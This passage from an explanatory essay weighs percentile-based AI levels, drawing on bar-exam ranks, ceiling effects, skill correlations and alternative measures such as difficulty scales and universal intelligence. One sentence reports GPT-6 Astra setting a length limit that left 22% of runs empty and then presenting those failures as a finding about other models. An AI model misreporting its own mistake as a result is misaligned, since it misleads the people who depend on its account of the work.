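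AI has done less well at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do in their own jobs. None met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, not even the two models that top Epoch's index of benchmark results.

An earlier round in October used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over, but at 65% a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then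 presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

No model passed any task partly because Epoch had already removed one, making basic charts, that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. Epoch also judged the work by its standard as an employer, not by a percentile, and a fair number of skilled adults might fall short of that standard too.

Results on freelance work are easier to relate to the scale. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI's work on real freelance projects, such as architecture, video and data analysis, with what a paid professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index was released. If the professionals were typical of their trades, a system at the bottom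 of Level 2 would match or beat them on roughly half the projects, and a Level 4 system on nearly all. Fable 5 is no longer the newest model in its line, and the figure has been rising fast, but its score was still far below Level 4.

Nobody appears to have assigned a 2026 system a level on the DeepMind scale, and the existing verdicts on AGI use other standards. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported in September that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. His standard is an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a person can do on a computer. That is much closer to Level 2, which starts at the median of skilled adults, than to Level 4.

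Mollick's examples fit the floor rule well. Fable 5.2 rebuilt a notoriously hard university literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick thinks the work would have taken people months, and checks found no major errors. But the first version, though accurate, was joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Mollick had to point out both problems, and the model then corrected each one in minutes.

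On this evidence, the systems of late 2026 fall short of Level 4 and belong at either Level 1 or Level 2. The 2023 paper never set the share of tasks a system must pass, so a tester who used mostly exam questions might rate them higher, while one who used mostly freelance projects would probably keep them at Level 1. AI already exceeds the 99th percentile at some of the hardest tasks, so its level depends mostly on how quickly its weak skills improve. If visual perception, judgement and consistency all improved within a year or two, a system could climb several levels in that time without a sudden leap in any single skill.

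## The case against percentiles for very general systems

A rise from Level 1 to Level 4 would mean little if percentiles were a poor measure of very general systems. One doubt is that a percentile depends heavily on which people the system is compared with, as a law exam from 2023 illustrates.

### One score, several ranks

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI gave no source for the percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that it likely came from a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they tend to score lower. Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score of 298 out of 400 and ranked it against other groups.

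| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows assume that scores follow a normal curve. For the whole exam among people who passed, the paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th. On this one task, the same answers would put GPT-4 at about Level 3 compared with the February group, at Level 2 compared with July or first-time takers, and at Level 1 compared with people who passed.

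The researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Whoever is right about GPT-4, the February group was weaker, with a median score of about 264 compared with 282 in July.

GPT-4's percentile also depended on the prompt. It answered 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly when given only an instruction, and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. Martínez estimates that this difference moved it from the 48th to the 82nd percentile of people who passed. A small change in score produces a large change in rank near the middle of a distribution, where many people have similar scores.

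Morris and colleagues recognized this problem in 2023, noting that an earlier definition of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, left open "what tasks?" and "which people?". For the second question, they chose skilled adults, whereas Burnell and colleagues chose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues do not equate their top profile with Level 4, but comparing the two definitions suggests that the "99th percentile" is a much lower bar on specialist tasks under the newer one.

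Law is again a good example, because Burnell and colleagues list legal knowledge among the things a system should remember. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, or roughly 0.5% of its adults. In a representative sample, the top 1% on a test of legal knowledge would therefore include nearly all the lawyers and about as many non-lawyers. A system could reach the 99th percentile while knowing less law than almost any practising lawyer. On a task with no specialists, such as spotting an object in a picture, changing the comparison group would make little difference.

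The best reply is that a percentile is meaningful once the tester names the comparison group. A rank among lawyers helps predict whether a firm would replace its staff with AI, and a rank among the general public helps predict whether a person with a legal problem would do better with AI than alone. Testers can publish both. But they would still have to decide whether a "skilled adult" in law is someone who sat the bar exam, someone who passed it or someone who practises. They should decide before they see the scores, or a developer could pick whichever group made its system look best.

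### Running out of room at the top

Percentiles also have trouble separating the best performers. The AIME figures in the 2026 jaggedness paper by Morris and colleagues illustrate this, although the paper does not draw the conclusion itself. If human scores follow a normal curve, with the average of 6.24 and the standard deviation of 3.5, the 99th percentile on this 15-question contest is at

6.24 + 2.33 × 3.5 ≈ 14.4

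Contestants earn one point per correct answer, so a person needs a perfect score of 15 to clear this threshold. A model's score can be fractional, like the 14.25 the paper gives for Gemini 3 Pro, so a model needs only more than about 14.4. A perfect score is 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or about the 99.4th percentile. No performance on the test can rank higher, so a gifted teenager and a system that could settle famous open problems might get the same score.

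This is a ceiling effect, which occurs when a test can't distinguish between performers near or beyond the top of its range. The figures are rough because they assume a normal curve, which would put about 0.6% of contestants above the maximum possible score.

Making a test harder, the obvious remedy, doesn't always make it demand more ability. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that test writers often add difficulty by bundling easy items together. A system that gets each simple sum right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, even though the individual sums are no harder. Most people may also score zero on a test hard enough to separate the best systems, leaving no human distribution to rank those systems against.

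Even with a perfect test, percentiles would compress differences at the top of the scale. A system that improved from three standard deviations above the human average to six would move from about the 99.87th percentile to the 99.9999999th. This very large improvement would raise its rank by only about 0.13 percentage points.

This compression matters less for Level 4 itself than it seems to, because a threshold only has to separate the systems that reach it from those that don't. A regulator whose rules began at Level 4 could apply them without knowing how far above the threshold a system was. The compression does matter to anyone who wants to know how fast AI is pulling away from people.

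### A profile that few people could match

A general Level 4 system would be in the top 1% on most cognitive tasks, so it is doubtful that "below superhuman" describes it fairly. This objection is inferred from the definition, not taken from a published critic.

The chance that one person is in the top 1% at ten skills depends heavily on how correlated those skills are. The table below assumes normally distributed skills with the same correlation between every pair.

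| Correlation between skills | Chance of being in the top 1% at all ten | Expected number among six billion adults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10^20 | none |
| 0.3 | about 1 in 14 million | about 430 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 60,000 |

Some people might match the strongest profile that Burnell and colleagues describe. The ten faculties it covers are broad, and between a few hundred and tens of thousands of people might be in the top 1% at all of them.

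The 2023 definition, by contrast, compares a system with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, including professional ones, where natural talent is not enough. If it took ten years to reach the top 1% of a profession, a person would need a century to do so in ten professions. A Level 4 system by this definition would have broader skills than anyone who has ever lived, even if some specialist could still beat it at each task.

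A decathlete can win a gold medal without being the best in the world at any of the ten events. Similarly, a Level 4 system is below superhuman when ranked task by task, but it would almost certainly beat every person on combined score across those tasks.

One defence of the scale is that "Exceptional" describes only how well a system does each task, while the General column records its breadth. Employers rarely need one person who can do everything. A large hospital already has a surgeon, a lawyer and an accountant, each of whom may be excellent, so a very broad system may be more fairly compared with an organisation than with a person. Level 4 would then be a reasonable label for the system's skill at each task, though not for its total power.

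That defence would be stronger if the scale recorded breadth in more detail. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel fault the scale for treating generality as either narrow or general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five levels of generality. An agent at the fourth level can operate across most human cognitive task domains. With a finer scale, testers could distinguish a system exceptional at a few dozen kinds of work from one exceptional at nearly all of them.

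### Human tasks are a small sample

All of these rankings use tasks that people can do. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that this is much too narrow because people are not general intelligences. He uses a strict definition, under which an agent is general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. AI systems had already learned to estimate a speaker's face from a voice, recover passwords from the sound of typing, and predict from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes. Unaided people cannot do these things and probably could not learn to, so they are not general by this definition.

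Yampolskiy also cites a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres carry signals from each eye to the brain. Suppose someone cut them in infancy and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun argues that the child would never learn to see as well, because the brain's wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. The order would make no difference to a program that treated every input alike. Human vision feels general only because people never have to interpret images scrambled in this way.

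Yampolskiy concludes from this that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, and that a system limited to human abilities is only human-level AI. Under this definition, a Level 4 system could outperform 99% of specialists at every human task and still not count as AGI. This position is consistent, but its definition of AGI is so demanding that perhaps no system will ever meet it.

The usual reply is that tests should cover the tasks people value. Morris and colleagues make this one of their six principles, counting social and artistic value as well as economic value. Yampolskiy's own paper quotes a similar view from François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles. Chollet argues that psychologists validate intelligence tests by checking how well the tests predict success at things people care about, so a test can be valid only relative to human values.

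This reply seems right for someone deciding whether to use a system. A person choosing an AI tutor doesn't need to know how it copes with scrambled optic nerves. The reply is less convincing for safety. A tester who drew up tasks from a list of occupations would miss the ability to recover passwords from the sound of typing, because that isn't part of an ordinary job. A bank's security team would still want to know whether a system could do it.

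### Measuring without a ranking

Zhou and colleagues rate the difficulty of test questions instead of ranking AI against people. They wrote 18 difficulty scales, most of which cover abilities such as logical reasoning or fields of knowledge such as natural science. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used the scale descriptions to rate 16,108 questions on every scale, from 0 to "5 or more". Its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people. A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, provided the question is no more demanding on any other scale.

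Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test included the hardest questions 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The researchers could avoid a ceiling by adding questions at level 7 or 8 for future systems, without much affecting the ratings of older ones. The scales don't use a reference population, so they avoid the problem that GPT-4's bar exam score illustrated. They also help predict results on new tasks. For example, a system with an ability of 2 in logic will probably fail a question that demands 4.

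However, these ability scores have no obvious practical meaning. A hospital manager told that a system scores 4.3 in natural science still does not know whether it is better than the staff. The method also still depends on human performance, since one scale is based on how long a fully competent person would need to finish the task. Testers could combine the two approaches by giving the same questions to a sample of specialists and marking the 99th percentile on each difficulty scale. This would show whether a system had passed that point and by how much.

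Shane Legg, a co-author of the 2023 scale, had earlier worked with Marcus Hutter on a more radical alternative. Their "universal intelligence" measures how well an agent achieves goals across all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which could be anything from a coin-guessing game to a simulated city. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum includes every environment but gives simpler ones more weight. For example, success in an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as equal success in one with a 20-bit description.

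This measure needs no human sample or agreed list of tasks, and it covers abilities that people lack. But no one can calculate it exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure length. Work that people care about, such as running a hospital, takes a long description and so receives almost no weight. Yampolskiy notes that averaging performance over all possible problems gives the "somewhat controversial" result that the AI of 2020 was already smarter than any person.

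*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with people without using percentiles. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten abilities, each worth up to 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics but nothing for storing new long-term memories. Under this cap, exceptional mathematical ability cannot make up for being unable to store new memories.

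Hendrycks and colleagues also set a target closer to what one person can achieve. They ask for abilities that well-educated people frequently have, and reject "a superhuman aggregate" of everyone's knowledge and skills. Anyone can check by hand whether a system solves the tasks, without recruiting thousands of people. But the score stops at 100%, so it cannot distinguish a system that only matches a well-educated adult from one at Level 4. They also say that the score does not directly predict automation, and predicting automation is one of the main reasons for comparing AI with people.

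### Whether to keep the word AGI

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, writing in 2026, would drop "AGI" as a single term. She compares the concept to a cloud that looked like one thing from a distance. When AI was narrow, the term pointed in a useful direction, even though people defined it differently. Now AI meets some definitions and falls far short of others, so two people can use the term to mean quite different systems. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, it may meet the various definitions at widely different times.

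The Levels of AGI scale partly addresses this complaint, because "Level 4" is more specific than "AGI". But Toner also quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who says people interpret phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in very different ways. Level 4's definition has the same weakness because it relies on the phrase "most cognitive tasks".

Toner prefers to name the specific developments that are expected to change things. Her examples include AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as people, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy or chips. These milestones don't describe a system's overall abilities, and each would need its own test, but for some warnings they would be more useful than a level. Morris and colleagues suggest that a system with strong coding skills could speed up AI research even if it remained weak at generating new research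 ideas. A government waiting for Level 4 could miss that acceleration.
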